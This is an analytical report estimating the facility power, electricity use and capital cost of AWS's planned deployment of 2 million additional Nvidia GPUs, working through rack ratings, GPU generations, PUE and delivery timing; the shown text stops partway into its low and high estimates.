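# Power, electricity and capital needed for AWS's 2 million additional Nvidia GPUs

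## What AWS and Nvidia announced and what they left out

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out computers in its data centers around the world. Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic behind today's artificial intelligence. On 26 August 2026, the companies said they plan to deploy 2 million additional Nvidia GPUs in AWS data centers during 2027 and 2028. They did not give the GPUs' power draw, their annual electricity use or the cost of the deployment. All three can be estimated from a few facts about the hardware, but the ranges are fairly wide, and much of the uncertainty comes from details the companies left out.

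### Two million on top of one million

The August plan extends an earlier one. At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, AWS (2026) announced that it would add "more than 1 million" Nvidia GPUs, including chips from the Blackwell and Rubin generations, starting that year. AWS gave no end date, but later that week Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, said sales would begin in 2026 and run through 2027, according to Nellis's (2026) Reuters report, *Nvidia to sell 1 million chips to Amazon by end of 2027*.

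By August, according to Amazon, demand had exceeded the expectations behind that first plan. The new 2 million GPUs are in addition to those in the first plan, bringing the total to about 3 million, or three times the original number. TweakTown's *Amazon triples its NVIDIA AI GPU order to 3 million chips* (2026) and Fierce Network's *AWS massively upsizes its Nvidia GPU order* both give the correct total. Any headline that says Amazon tripled its order to 2 million mistakes the new batch for the total. Power and cost figures for all 3 million GPUs will be 50% higher than those for the new 2 million alone.

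TweakTown reported that the 2 million GPUs span three generations, Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra. Amazon did not name any models in its announcement. Nvidia began production shipments of Rubin systems only in August 2026, so much of the plan depends on products that were new or not yet shipping when the companies announced it.

Amazon and Nvidia gave different dates for the 2 million GPUs. Amazon's "2027 and 2028" runs from January 2027 to December 2028. Nvidia reported its quarterly results on the day of the announcement, and in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said AWS "is deploying" the GPUs from "this quarter" through the second quarter of fiscal 2029. Nvidia's fiscal year runs almost a year ahead of the calendar year. Its third quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on 25 October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings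 of $115.8 Billion* (2026), so Kress's window runs from about August 2026 to July 2028.

Both windows last about two years and imply an average of about 250,000 GPUs a quarter, but they are roughly five months apart. The most likely explanation, which neither company has confirmed, is that Nvidia was describing when it ships the chips and Amazon when it starts using them. Amazon's dates are better for estimating electricity demand, because the GPUs draw no power until they are installed. Payments may follow Nvidia's dates more closely.

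The two plans also overlap. If the March GPUs arrive through 2027, AWS will install chips from both batches that year, so its total Nvidia deployment for 2027 will exceed the part of the 2 million installed that year.

### The rest of the package

The August agreement also covers several of the other chips that GPUs need around them. AWS will offer Nvidia's Vera central processing units (CPUs), which run ordinary program code and hand work to the GPUs. Some will be built into Rubin systems and others will be standalone. The standalone CPUs are meant partly for agentic AI systems, which carry out tasks over many steps, because these systems run a lot of conventional software between calls to a model.

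AWS and Nvidia will also work together on the networks that connect GPUs for large training jobs. This continues their first deal, in March, which Buck told Reuters included Nvidia's ConnectX and Spectrum-X networking equipment. Nellis considered that significant because AWS had spent years perfecting its own equipment.

The announcement also covers Trainium, the AI accelerator that Amazon designs and deploys alongside Nvidia's GPUs. AWS had already said that future Trainium chips would support NVLink Fusion, an Nvidia technology for fast links between chips. Amazon's chip-design unit, Annapurna Labs, will now also work with Nvidia's custom high-bandwidth memory. Amazon wrote that this "would give" Trainium faster and more power-efficient memory, wording that does not commit it to a product or a date. Trainium chips are not counted in the 2 million GPUs, so their power demand is additional.

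Finally, the companies plan to build "AI factories" (Nvidia's term for data centers dedicated to AI) for the US government, with 100,000 GPUs on AWS infrastructure secure enough for classified national-security work. Amazon doesn't make clear whether the 2 million includes these GPUs. Adding them would raise the total by only 5 percent, which makes little difference to an estimate.

### How firm is the plan?

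Amazon wrote in its key takeaways that AWS "will deploy" the GPUs, but in the body of the same text that the companies "plan to deploy" them. Kress used the present tense. TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs* also had a headline saying that Amazon "is buying" the chips. Of these four claims, the published terms support only "plan to deploy", which does not establish that AWS has signed a contract for 2 million units or would owe Nvidia anything if it took fewer.

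At the start of the earnings call, Nvidia's head of investor relations, Toshiya Hari, warned that forward-looking statements rest on current expectations, that actual results may differ materially and that the company assumes no obligation to update them. The warning is routine, and US securities law gives companies a reason to include it whether or not they have doubts. It still means that the plan could shrink or be delayed without either company announcing the change.

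There is some evidence that AWS is acting on the plan. Kress said Nvidia had already received purchase orders for its Vera Rubin systems from "every major hyperscaler", meaning the companies that run very large data centers. That group must include AWS, though she gave no quantities. Demand also looks strong. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said it was "running ahead of every forecast". Huang had an interest in saying so, and he had resigned by the next earnings call, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. But Nvidia also gave figures. Customers' forecasts pointed to its growth doubling in the following year, but it expected to grow only about 70 percent because it could not get enough supply. It expected the shortage to last at least through fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, and more than half of Kress's delivery window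 falls before then. Late delivery therefore seems more likely than cancellation, and 2 million by the end of 2028 is best read as a target.

### What the companies did not disclose

Neither AWS nor Nvidia published the details needed to convert the GPU count directly into gigawatts or dollars.

| Not disclosed | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Price | The cost estimate has to start from general figures for Nvidia hardware. A customer of this size may pay less. |
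| Power | The estimate has to start from the specifications of each rack. |
| Sites | Climate and cooling design change the power overhead, and the local grid decides where the electricity comes from. |
| Split between 2027 and 2028 | Electricity use in 2027 could be small or large for the same final total. |
| Product mix | Newer generations draw more power per GPU and cost more. |
| Customers | Training, commercial services and government work keep machines busy to different degrees. |
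| Whether the order is binding | The 2 million may turn out smaller or later. |

AWS and Nvidia also did not say whether AWS will retire older servers to make room for the new GPUs. If it does, its net demand for power will rise by less than the new GPUs consume. An estimate based on the 2 million GPUs therefore gives the gross increase in demand.

AWS may already have found sites that it has not disclosed. Huang told analysts on the August call that customers often have to secure land, power and a building shell two or three years ahead. On that schedule, AWS would have needed to arrange much of the space for 2027 before the announcement.

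Nvidia gave more detail about other projects on the same call. It said that a campus in Portsmouth, which OpenAI will use, should support 4.25 gigawatts and could hold about 1.5 million GPUs in each hardware generation. Huang put the cost of a data center at about $60 billion per gigawatt. These figures can help check estimates for AWS that start from the hardware, although AWS's buildings and contracts differ.

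### From one GPU to a data center

An AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers. To produce text or an image, a computer multiplies those numbers by others and adds the results, billions or trillions of times. Most of these multiplications do not depend on each other, so a GPU can do many of them at once. It has thousands of simple units that apply the same operation to different numbers, whereas a CPU has fewer, more powerful cores suited to instructions that must run in order. Fast memory sits beside the GPU because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle much of the time, without data to process.

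At this scale, the industry uses "GPU" to mean a finished module or *package*. Large models do not fit on one, so Nvidia joins many together. Its NVL72 rack is a liquid-cooled cabinet in which 72 GPU packages work as one system. The rack also holds CPUs, power supplies and the switches that pass data between the chips. Networks connect the racks, sometimes thousands of them.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat, so much of a data center is equipment for supplying power and removing heat. Transformers step down the voltage from the grid, batteries and generators provide power during outages, and pumps, chillers or fans provide cooling. Storage and network equipment also take up space and use power.

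### Power, energy and capital spending

*Power* is the rate at which equipment uses electricity. A large data center draws hundreds of megawatts (MW), and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Energy* is power multiplied by time, so equipment drawing 1 GW nonstop for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Power determines how big the grid connection has to be, while the electricity bill and the fuel that power stations burn depend on energy.

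*IT power* is what the computing, network and storage equipment draws. *Facility power* is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's energy use divided by that of its IT equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, the site uses another 20 units of energy for every 100 that the IT equipment uses. PUE is an average over time, and the overhead can be higher on a hot afternoon, so a site needs a larger electrical connection than its annual PUE suggests.

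Companies often quote gigawatts without saying whether they mean power for the whole facility or only for its computers, as Nvidia does with its 4.25 gigawatts of "AI factory capacity." At a PUE of 1.2, a site with 1 GW of facility power has only about 0.83 GW for its computers, so comparing one project's facility power with another's computer power would be misleading.

Data centers also rarely run at their limit all the time, because work fluctuates, machines break down and operators hold some capacity in reserve. The *load factor* is the average power drawn divided by the capacity provided. At a load factor of 75 percent, a 1 GW facility uses about 6.6 TWh a year instead of 8.76.

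*Capital spending*, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment. Electricity and wages are operating costs, not capex. A company pays for a server at about the time it receives it but records the expense over several years as depreciation, so a surge in capex shows up in cash flow well before it has its full effect on profit.

### The chain of calculation

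These definitions are enough to get from a number of GPUs to the quantities the companies left out.

1. **GPUs to racks.** Divide the number of GPU packages by the number in each rack.
2. **Racks to IT power.** Multiply the racks by the power each one draws, then add an allowance for storage, networks and other servers outside the GPU racks.
3. **IT power to facility power.** Multiply by PUE.
4. **Facility power to electricity.** Multiply by the load factor and by 8,760 hours to get energy per year.
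5. **Facility power to capital.** Multiply by a cost per gigawatt. Alternatively, add up the price of the racks and the cost of the buildings and power equipment, and see whether the two methods agree.

An example with invented round numbers shows the steps. At 72 GPUs per rack, 72,000 GPUs would fill 1,000 racks. If each rack drew 100 kW, together they would need 100 MW, and adding 10 percent for other equipment would bring IT power to 110 MW. A PUE of 1.2 gives 132 MW of facility power. With a load factor of 75 percent, the site would draw 99 MW on average and use about 0.87 TWh in a year. At $50 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $6.6 billion to build and equip.

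Errors compound because the steps multiply. Four inputs that are each 10 percent too high produce an answer that is 46 percent too high. If AWS deploys 10 percent fewer GPUs in the same mix, power, electricity and capital all fall by 10 percent. The load factor affects only the electricity, because a half-idle data center costs as much to build as a busy one.

Dividing 2 million by 72 may not give the right number of racks, because Nvidia has at times counted each piece of silicon inside a package as a GPU, and some of the GPUs may not go into racks of 72.

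## Counting the GPUs: models, racks and delivery dates

Nvidia has used the word GPU both for a chip *package* and for each large *die* inside it, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A Blackwell Ultra or Rubin package contains two of these dies, so "2 million GPUs" could mean 2 million packages with about 4 million dies, or only 1 million packages. If the companies counted dies, the estimates of power, electricity and cost all fall by half.

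### Packages or dies?

At its GTC conference in 2025, Nvidia said it would count each die as a GPU from the Rubin generation onwards. A rack of 72 Rubin packages, each with two dies, therefore became the "Vera Rubin NVL144". *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), a study of the platform by the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that Nvidia dropped that count in late December 2025 and renamed the same rack NVL72, shortly before confirming the name at the CES trade show.

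AWS announced both of its GPU plans after that change, so Nvidia's current definition should apply to them. AWS's product listings also count packages. *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025) lists 72 GPUs for the larger of two Blackwell systems, which is the number of packages in the rack. In August 2026 AWS (2026) listed a server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 2.1 terabytes (TB) of GPU memory, or about 260 gigabytes (GB) per GPU. This is close to the 288 GB in a package and far more than the 144 GB for each die. The small difference from 288 GB probably comes from how AWS defines a terabyte.

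Neither listing shows whether AWS counts each die as a GPU, because Nvidia only began naming racks by die count with Rubin. AWS's Rubin products are better evidence. AiSeek's *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026), a summary of AWS's release notice, gives 72 GPUs for a full rack, whereas counting dies would give 144.

Kress's figures for the Portsmouth campus on Nvidia's August call also suggest that "GPU" means a package rather than a die. She gave 4.25 GW for 1.5 million GPUs, or 2.8 kW per GPU. According to Chu and colleagues, a Rubin package draws up to 1.8 kW at Nvidia's more efficient setting and up to 2.3 kW at its fastest. That leaves a plausible 0.5 to 1 kW per package for CPUs, networks and cooling. If Kress had meant dies, the site would have 5.7 kW per package, more than twice what a package can draw. She gave the AWS figure on the same call and presumably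 used the same unit.

Some evidence supports counting each die as a GPU. An Nvidia blog post from October 2025 still gives the planned Kyber rack 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, counting four dies in each of 144 packages, even though Nvidia added a note to the post about the name change. The rack's later name, Kyber NVL144, matches the number of packages given in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), so the 576 is probably left over from the old counting system.

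It seems at least 90 percent likely that the 2 million GPUs are packages rather than dies. This is a judgement, since Amazon's announcement does not define a GPU. The estimates that follow count packages, so a reader who thinks the companies meant dies can halve them.

### From packages to racks

At 72 packages per rack, 2 million packages fill about 27,800 NVL72 racks. If the 2 million were dies, AWS would need about 13,900. To spread 27,800 racks evenly over 2027 and 2028, AWS would have to install about 38 a day.

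Chu and colleagues list 36 Vera CPUs and 36 switch chips in a Vera Rubin rack, alongside the GPUs. Each tray holds four GPU packages and two CPUs, so a full rack has 18 of these trays. If all 2 million GPUs were Rubins in such racks, they would come with about 1 million Vera CPUs. The standalone Vera CPUs in the August agreement would be extra.

Not all the GPUs will go into NVL72 racks. AWS also rents out servers with eight GPUs each, and still does with Rubin. In *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (2026), Buck recommends the eight-GPU version for models of up to about 1 trillion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) and the full racks for larger ones. Neither company has published how many GPUs will go into each, but Chu and colleagues found that most of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs went into the rack-scale design.

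If 10 percent of AWS's GPUs go into the smaller servers, those 200,000 GPUs would need 25,000 eight-GPU servers, and the other 1.8 million would fill 25,000 racks. This would change the floor plan considerably but probably have much less effect on total power, because the GPU packages use the most power in both designs. The figure of 27,800 is therefore best read as a rack equivalent that expresses the size of the deployment, and AWS may never have exactly that many racks.

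### The three generations

For the estimates, the most important differences between Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra are the amount of silicon in each package, the rack it goes into and when AWS can get it.

| | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Rubin Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per package | 2 | 2 | 4 in the original design, reportedly now 2 |
| Memory per package | 288 GB | 288 GB of a faster type | 1 TB in the original design |
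| Main rack | NVL72 | NVL72 | Kyber, with 144 packages |
| Availability on AWS | Since late 2025 | Since 1 December 2026 | Not yet available; Nvidia planned to launch it in the second half of 2027 |

Blackwell Ultra is the established product, and AWS began renting out full racks of it on 2 December 2025 (*Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, 2025). AWS is still expanding the range, and introduced its eight-GPU Blackwell Ultra servers in Hyderabad and São Paulo two days after the August announcement. Some of the 2 million GPUs could easily be Blackwell Ultras, especially if AWS cannot get enough Rubins at first.

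Rubin keeps the two-die layout and memory capacity of Blackwell Ultra but has far more computing power per package. AWS released its Rubin racks and eight-GPU servers on 1 December 2026. Buck puts the GPU computing power of the racks at 2.3 times that of their Blackwell Ultra predecessors, and that of the smaller servers at 2.6 times. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, claimed two and a half times the performance for inference (running a finished model) and nearly twice for training. Estimating how much computing AWS is buying therefore requires knowing the generation of the GPUs as well as their number.

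Nvidia sold a version of the Blackwell rack that spread the 72 GPUs over two cabinets, because many data centers could not yet support a single rack drawing more than 100 kW. According to Chu and colleagues, the Rubin rack comes only in the dense, single-cabinet version. AWS will need halls with enough power and liquid cooling for it, or will have to use the eight-GPU servers instead.

### Doubts about Rubin Ultra and Kyber

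Rubin Ultra is the hardest of the three to plan for. Nvidia originally designed it as a package of four dies but was reported in June 2026 to have gone back to two. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design* (Zuhair) cites the Taiwanese outlet Ctee. A four-die package is so large that heat and mechanical stress may warp it, which would leave fewer usable packages. *Probleme beim Packaging* (Schilling) also attributes the change to packaging problems.

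Zuhair expected no overall loss of performance, because Nvidia would put two of the smaller packages on a board, keeping four dies and the same total memory. Tom's Hardware described the change as halving the computing power of each package. These accounts are compatible, but the effect on AWS depends on what it ordered. A fixed number of packages would contain half as much Rubin Ultra silicon as under the original design, while a fixed amount of computing would require twice as many packages. AWS announced its plan about two months after the reports, so its 2 million more likely refers to the smaller packages.

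In July, SemiAnalysis claimed that the Kyber rack had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028. Kyber puts 144 packages in one cabinet, with the computing trays standing vertically in front of the switch trays. A large circuit board, the midplane, connects the two. Tom's Hardware reported that the board is close to a square metre in area and consists of three 26-layer sections pressed together, for a total of 78 layers. Its copper lines are at most 25 micrometres apart and have to carry very fast signals without distorting them. Replacing it with cables would take more than 20,000 of them. According to SemiAnalysis, the board was still too difficult to manufacture.

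Nvidia's fallback was to join two current racks back to back, but it dropped the plan after cloud customers objected to what SemiAnalysis called its "odd design and heavy operational burden" (quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*). SemiAnalysis concluded that Nvidia had no proven way to connect more Rubin Ultra GPUs in one system than the current rack allows.

Nvidia denied the delay, telling Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact," but did not answer when asked whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). In mid-July, Nvidia chief executive Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the Kyber reports (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

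Some delay to Kyber seems more likely than not. SemiAnalysis identified a specific and plausible manufacturing problem. Nvidia's reply would be true even if the company had already moved Kyber to 2028 on its own schedule. Still, much of the press coverage repeated SemiAnalysis's claim without confirming it.

A late Kyber rack would not necessarily make the Rubin Ultra chips late. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cites Taiwanese supply-chain sources who said the rumored delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap. Tom's Hardware suggested that Rubin Ultra systems in 2027 could match the size of the current rack. In that case, AWS could still receive its GPU packages but would need more racks.

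News since then has been better for Rubin, which does not depend on Kyber. Shilov reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter from August to October 2026. That was about 19 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue, close to the 20 percent Kress had forecast in August. Rubin's share of the GPUs shipped was probably lower, because Rubin systems cost more per GPU. Shilov also reported that Nvidia had raised its forecast for fiscal 2028. Supply had been limiting growth, so the higher forecast may mean that Nvidia has secured more components.

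### Counting each GPU once

The March and August plans overlap in both products and timing. Nvidia executives said in May that the March plan consisted of "more than one million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs", as quoted in The Stack's *Unsatisfied with AWS's choice of 850+ EC2 instances types?*. An outside observer therefore could not tell which plan a Rubin rack belongs to if AWS switches it on in mid-2027.

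This matters when comparing the estimates with Amazon's figures. If AWS installed half of each batch in 2027, its spending and power use that year would reflect 1.5 million new GPUs, 500,000 from the March plan and 1 million from the August plan. Attributing all of this to the August plan would overstate that plan's first-year cost by 50%.

In its August announcement, Amazon described the 2 million GPUs as "additional" to its March plan for more than 1 million. If that wording still holds, AWS will install them on top of whatever remains of the March plan. Garman's keynote was less clear. According to Haranas, he said that AWS had built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and planned to deploy "2 million more over the next two years", which could also mean 2 million in total over that period, including the remainder of the March plan. He was probably giving a short version of the August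 commitment.

It is less clear whether the 2 million includes the government's 100,000 GPUs. Amazon lists them separately in its key takeaways, which could suggest that they are extra, but it also says the 2 million will go into its global infrastructure, "including AI factories", and it uses the same term for the government facilities. Fierce Network described them as part of the expanded deal, which is consistent with either reading. The estimates here include them in the 2 million, mainly to avoid counting them twice. If they are extra, AWS will need about 1,400 more racks, and Amazon gives no dates for installing them.

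The timing of Rubin's release on AWS also supports the idea that Kress was counting shipments and Amazon was counting GPUs in use. AWS released Rubin about four months after Nvidia's first production shipments, close to the five-month gap between the two companies' dates, although AWS may not have received its first systems in August. Buck used Amazon's dates for the deployment in his December post.

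### Three possible mixes

Neither AWS nor Nvidia has published a breakdown by GPU generation, so the later estimates use three assumed mixes meant to cover a reasonable range of outcomes. These mixes are not forecasts by either company or any analyst.

| Assumed mix | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Rubin Ultra | Cabinets if all hold 72 | Cabinets if Rubin Ultra uses Kyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early delivery | 30% (600,000) | 60% (1.2 million) | 10% (200,000) | 27,800 | 26,400 |
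| Central | 10% (200,000) | 70% (1.4 million) | 20% (400,000) | 27,800 | 25,000 |
| Late delivery | 5% (100,000) | 45% (900,000) | 50% (1 million) | 27,800 | 20,800 |

In the central mix, we assume Rubin will be the main product for most of the period. AWS released its Blackwell Ultra racks in December 2025 and its Rubin racks almost exactly a year later. If Rubin Ultra follows after another year, AWS customers will first get it around December 2027. Production would take time to build up, so AWS would probably continue to install ordinary Rubins during 2028. At the average pace of 250,000 GPUs a quarter, the 20 percent share for Rubin Ultra equals a little over a quarter and a half of deliveries. The 10 percent share for Blackwell Ultra equals less than one quarter and covers systems that AWS receives before Rubin is plentiful.

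In the early mix, AWS takes much of its order before Nvidia can make enough Rubin GPUs, so Blackwell Ultra accounts for nearly two and a half quarters of deliveries at the average pace. AWS might accept this if its customers valued an older GPU now more than a newer one a year later. Kress's delivery window, which began in August 2026, makes this mix more plausible than Amazon's dates do, but Rubin's strong first quarter makes it less plausible.

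The late mix assumes that shortages or unfinished data centers push much of the deployment into 2028, when Rubin Ultra should be available. It requires 1 million Rubin Ultras, a full year of deliveries at the average pace. Nvidia would need to be producing them in volume by about the start of 2028 or catch up later that year. If Nvidia delays the chips as well as the Kyber rack, AWS would probably buy more ordinary Rubins instead. A 50% share for Rubin Ultra is therefore towards the high end, and the mix is useful mainly for showing how much power and money the newest hardware could require.

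The evidence since August fits the central mix best, because Rubin has arrived on AWS and its sales have come close to Nvidia's forecast. The largest remaining uncertainty is Rubin Ultra. If Nvidia kept 144 positions in the Kyber rack but filled each with two of the smaller packages, the rack would hold 288 packages, and the late mix would need only about 17,400 cabinets.

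## Estimating the data-center power

In the central mix, the 2 million GPUs would need about 6.7 GW of facility power. The plausible range is wide, from 5.3 to 8.8 GW. All of these estimates come from one formula:

*Facility power = racks × power per rack × (1 + share for other IT equipment) × PUE*

The 2 million GPUs are equivalent to about 27,800 racks, as calculated earlier. Power per rack depends on the GPU generation and on a power setting the operator chooses. Each mix contains three generations, so the first step is to multiply the number of racks of each generation by its power per rack and add the results.

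### Power ratings of the racks

The Blackwell Ultra rack has the least disputed power rating. Lenovo, which sells a version of it, rates it at 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW. Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment, has published a data-hall design for racks of up to 142 kW, according to Converge Digest. The estimates here use 140 kW.

The Vera Rubin rack has more than one power rating because the GPU has two default power settings. Nvidia calls the 2.3 kW setting *MaxP* and the more efficient 1.8 kW setting *MaxQ*, and both use identical hardware. Chu and colleagues explain that software sets the limit and that operators can choose any other value up to 2.3 kW.

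Nvidia rates the whole rack at 227 kW at MaxP. The evidence for MaxQ is less direct but fairly consistent. According to Chu and colleagues, MaxP raises the rack's power draw by 20 percent, which puts MaxQ at about 189 kW. Subtracting 0.5 kW for each of the 72 packages from the MaxP rating gives 191 kW. Manish AI, in *Why Vera Rubin Changes Everything About Cooling*, gives 187 kW, and Hashrate Index gives about 190 kW. Therefore, 190 kW seems safe to use.

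An example site in Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* gives a much lower figure of 156 kW per rack, with 240 MW for computing and cooling shared among 1,536 GPU racks. This is probably an average for a site where software prevents the racks from all drawing full power at once. Each of the site's four halls has 24 groups of racks, which is the number Nvidia specifies for its power-managed design, while its ordinary design has only 18. With 18 groups per hall, the same 240 MW would provide 208 kW per rack, about enough for a rack at MaxQ with its supporting equipment and cooling. Another possible explanation is that the site holds Blackwell Ultra racks, since the overview covers both Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin. Under either explanation, 156 kW is not the rating of a Vera Rubin rack.

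The same overview lists a "cabinet TDP" of 330 kW for Vera Rubin. This looks like the capacity of the rack's power supplies, although TDP, or thermal design power, normally means the power level engineers use to plan cooling and electrical supply. Chu and colleagues describe four power shelves of 110 kW each, including one spare, which leaves 330 kW. The overview's 198 kW for the older type of rack likewise equals the combined capacity of the six 33 kW shelves in Lenovo's Blackwell Ultra rack. Using 330 kW would overstate the MaxP rating by 45 percent. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a product page from the server maker GIGABYTE, lists up to 240 kW, and the small difference from 227 kW could be a safety margin.

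Rubin Ultra has no settled power rating. Nvidia introduced the Kyber rack in 2025 as a 600 kW cabinet. With 144 packages, that is 4.2 kW per package, or 300 kW for every 72. Tom's Hardware put the original four-die package alone at 3.6 kW, so 144 of them would use 518 kW and leave little for the rest of the cabinet. The design has since changed. In technical notes on the version Nvidia displayed in March 2026, Lockwood thought the rack had lost half its GPU density but could not tell whether it was now a 300 kW rack. At 300 kW, a rack with 144 packages would use only 150 kW for every 72.

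The estimates assume 227 kW for every 72 Rubin Ultras, which is the MaxP rating for Rubin and about midway between 150 and 300 kW. If Nvidia has gone back to two dies per package, as Taiwanese press reports suggested, 227 kW could be too high.

### Why the chip's own power is too low

Multiplying 2 million by the 1.8 kW of a Rubin package at MaxQ gives 3.6 GW, but this leaves out much of the rack's power. At MaxQ, the 72 packages account for about 130 kW of the rack's 190 kW, so the rack draws 2.6 kW per package. At MaxP, they account for 166 kW of 227 kW, and the rack draws 3.2 kW per package. Blackwell Ultra is similar, with Lockwood listing a maximum of 1.4 kW for the chip in this rack, or about 101 kW for all 72.

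The rest of the power goes to CPUs, switch chips, network adapters and storage, or is lost in voltage conversion. Chu and colleagues estimate that each board, with two GPUs and one CPU, receives about 4.8 kW. When both GPUs draw their full 2.3 kW, only 0.2 kW remains for the CPU, which can use more when the GPUs are less busy. The rack's 36 boards together use about 173 kW, which leaves 54 kW of the MaxP rating for everything else in the rack.

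The chips on a board share one power budget, so adding up every chip's maximum power would overstate the total. The rack rating already accounts for this.

AWS also offers eight-GPU servers, which use a little more power per GPU than racks at MaxQ. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide by the server manufacturer 2CRSi, gives about 24 kW per Rubin server, or 3 kW per GPU. If 10 percent of the 2 million GPUs went into these servers instead of MaxQ racks, facility power would rise by only about 0.1 GW.

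### Bounds for the racks alone

The rack ratings give simple bounds for 2 million packages, before adding any other equipment or cooling.

| If all 2 million packages were in | Power per 72 packages | Total for the racks |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra NVL72 racks | 140 kW | 3.9 GW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 racks at MaxQ | 190 kW | 5.3 GW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 racks at MaxP | 227 kW | 6.3 GW |
| Kyber racks of the original 600 kW design | 300 kW | 8.3 GW |

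The lowest and highest estimates in the table are both very unlikely. AWS has little reason to buy 2 million Blackwell Ultras now that it offers Rubin. The original Kyber design would require Nvidia to return to the larger package and base the whole order on a rack that has reportedly slipped to 2028. Most realistic estimates for the racks therefore fall between 5 and 6.3 GW.

### Other IT equipment

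Besides the racks, a data center needs storage, control servers and a large network. The central estimate adds 10 percent for this equipment. That share is less certain than the rack ratings, partly because manufacturers differ in which equipment they count as part of a rack.

In Nvidia's example site, the central network, storage and shared services have a load of 22.8 MW, including their cooling. That is 9.5 percent of the 240 MW for the computing halls.

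Siemens gives a lower figure for its Vera Rubin reference design, in which 32 groups of racks have a total IT load of about 103 MW. If each group contains 16 GPU racks, as in Nvidia's example, the load comes to 201 kW per GPU rack, about 6 percent more than the MaxQ rating. However, Siemens may have included less storage and central networking than AWS would need.

Another check comes from Chu and colleagues, who estimate that more efficient optical connections in a cluster of eight-GPU Rubin servers would cut networking power by 10 percent but total power by only about 1 percent. Networking must therefore use about a tenth of the cluster's power.

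These figures overlap, so adding them would count some equipment twice. A range of 5 to 15 percent seems reasonable. It does not cover the standalone Vera CPUs in the August agreement. The companies have not published how many of these CPUs it includes, and a large order would add to the total.

### Cooling and electrical losses

AWS reported an average PUE of 1.14 across its data centers in 2025, down from 1.15 in 2024. The figure comes from AWS's own power meters. The central estimate uses 1.14. Using 1.15 would raise the result by about 1 percent.

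New sites could have a lower PUE. Data Center Dynamics (2024) reported that AWS expected a PUE of 1.08 from its newest electrical, mechanical and liquid-cooling designs, and that its best site had reached 1.04 in 2023. Local conditions can also raise PUE. AWS's *United Kingdom Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 1.23 for its London region in 2025. Amazon puts the average for the public cloud industry at 1.25.

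Vera Rubin should reduce the electricity needed for cooling because it can run on water at 45°C, which outside air can often cool without power-hungry chillers. Nvidia expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only during the hottest part of the year, whereas one in Arizona would need it for much of the year. But AWS may not use such warm water everywhere. Chu and colleagues found that most operators installing Blackwell were still designing for water at 20 to 30°C, even though Blackwell can also run on water above 40°C.

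Facility capacity has to exceed what an annual PUE implies, sometimes by a wide margin. Siemens (2026) sized its Vera Rubin design at 136 MW of facility capacity for 100 MW of IT load, a ratio of 1.36. Siemens does not break down the extra 36 MW, which may include spare capacity as well as cooling. At the same ratio, AWS would need about 8 GW of facility capacity under the central estimate, though the sites would normally draw less.

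### The central estimate

The table applies these ratings to the central mix, with all the GPUs converted to racks of 72.

| Generation | Racks of 72 | Power per rack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 2,778 | 140 kW | 0.39 GW |
| Rubin | 19,444 | 190 kW | 3.69 GW |
| Rubin Ultra | 5,556 | 227 kW | 1.26 GW |
| All | 27,778 | 192 kW on average | 5.34 GW |

Adding 10 percent for other IT equipment brings IT power to 5.88 GW. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.14 gives 6.70 GW of facility power, or about 3.4 kW per GPU. This is roughly what the data centers would draw in average weather if all the IT equipment ran at its rated power.

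The result depends heavily on the assumption that AWS will run its Rubins at MaxQ. MaxP uses 20 percent more power but improves performance by much less than that, according to Chu and colleagues. An operator with limited electricity can therefore get more computing from the same site by running more GPUs at MaxQ. Chu and colleagues also report that several hyperscalers and AI labs have run their GPUs below maximum power, either to improve efficiency or because power was scarce.

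AWS could also reasonably choose MaxP. Nvidia cannot make enough GPUs to meet demand, so where AWS has spare electricity, it may want as much work as possible from each GPU. Customers who rent whole racks from AWS may also expect full performance. AWS could change the setting by site or by job, and neither company has published its plans. MaxQ seems more likely for most of the fleet because power is often hard to obtain, but the high estimate uses MaxP.

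### Low and high estimates

The low and high estimates change several inputs at once.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
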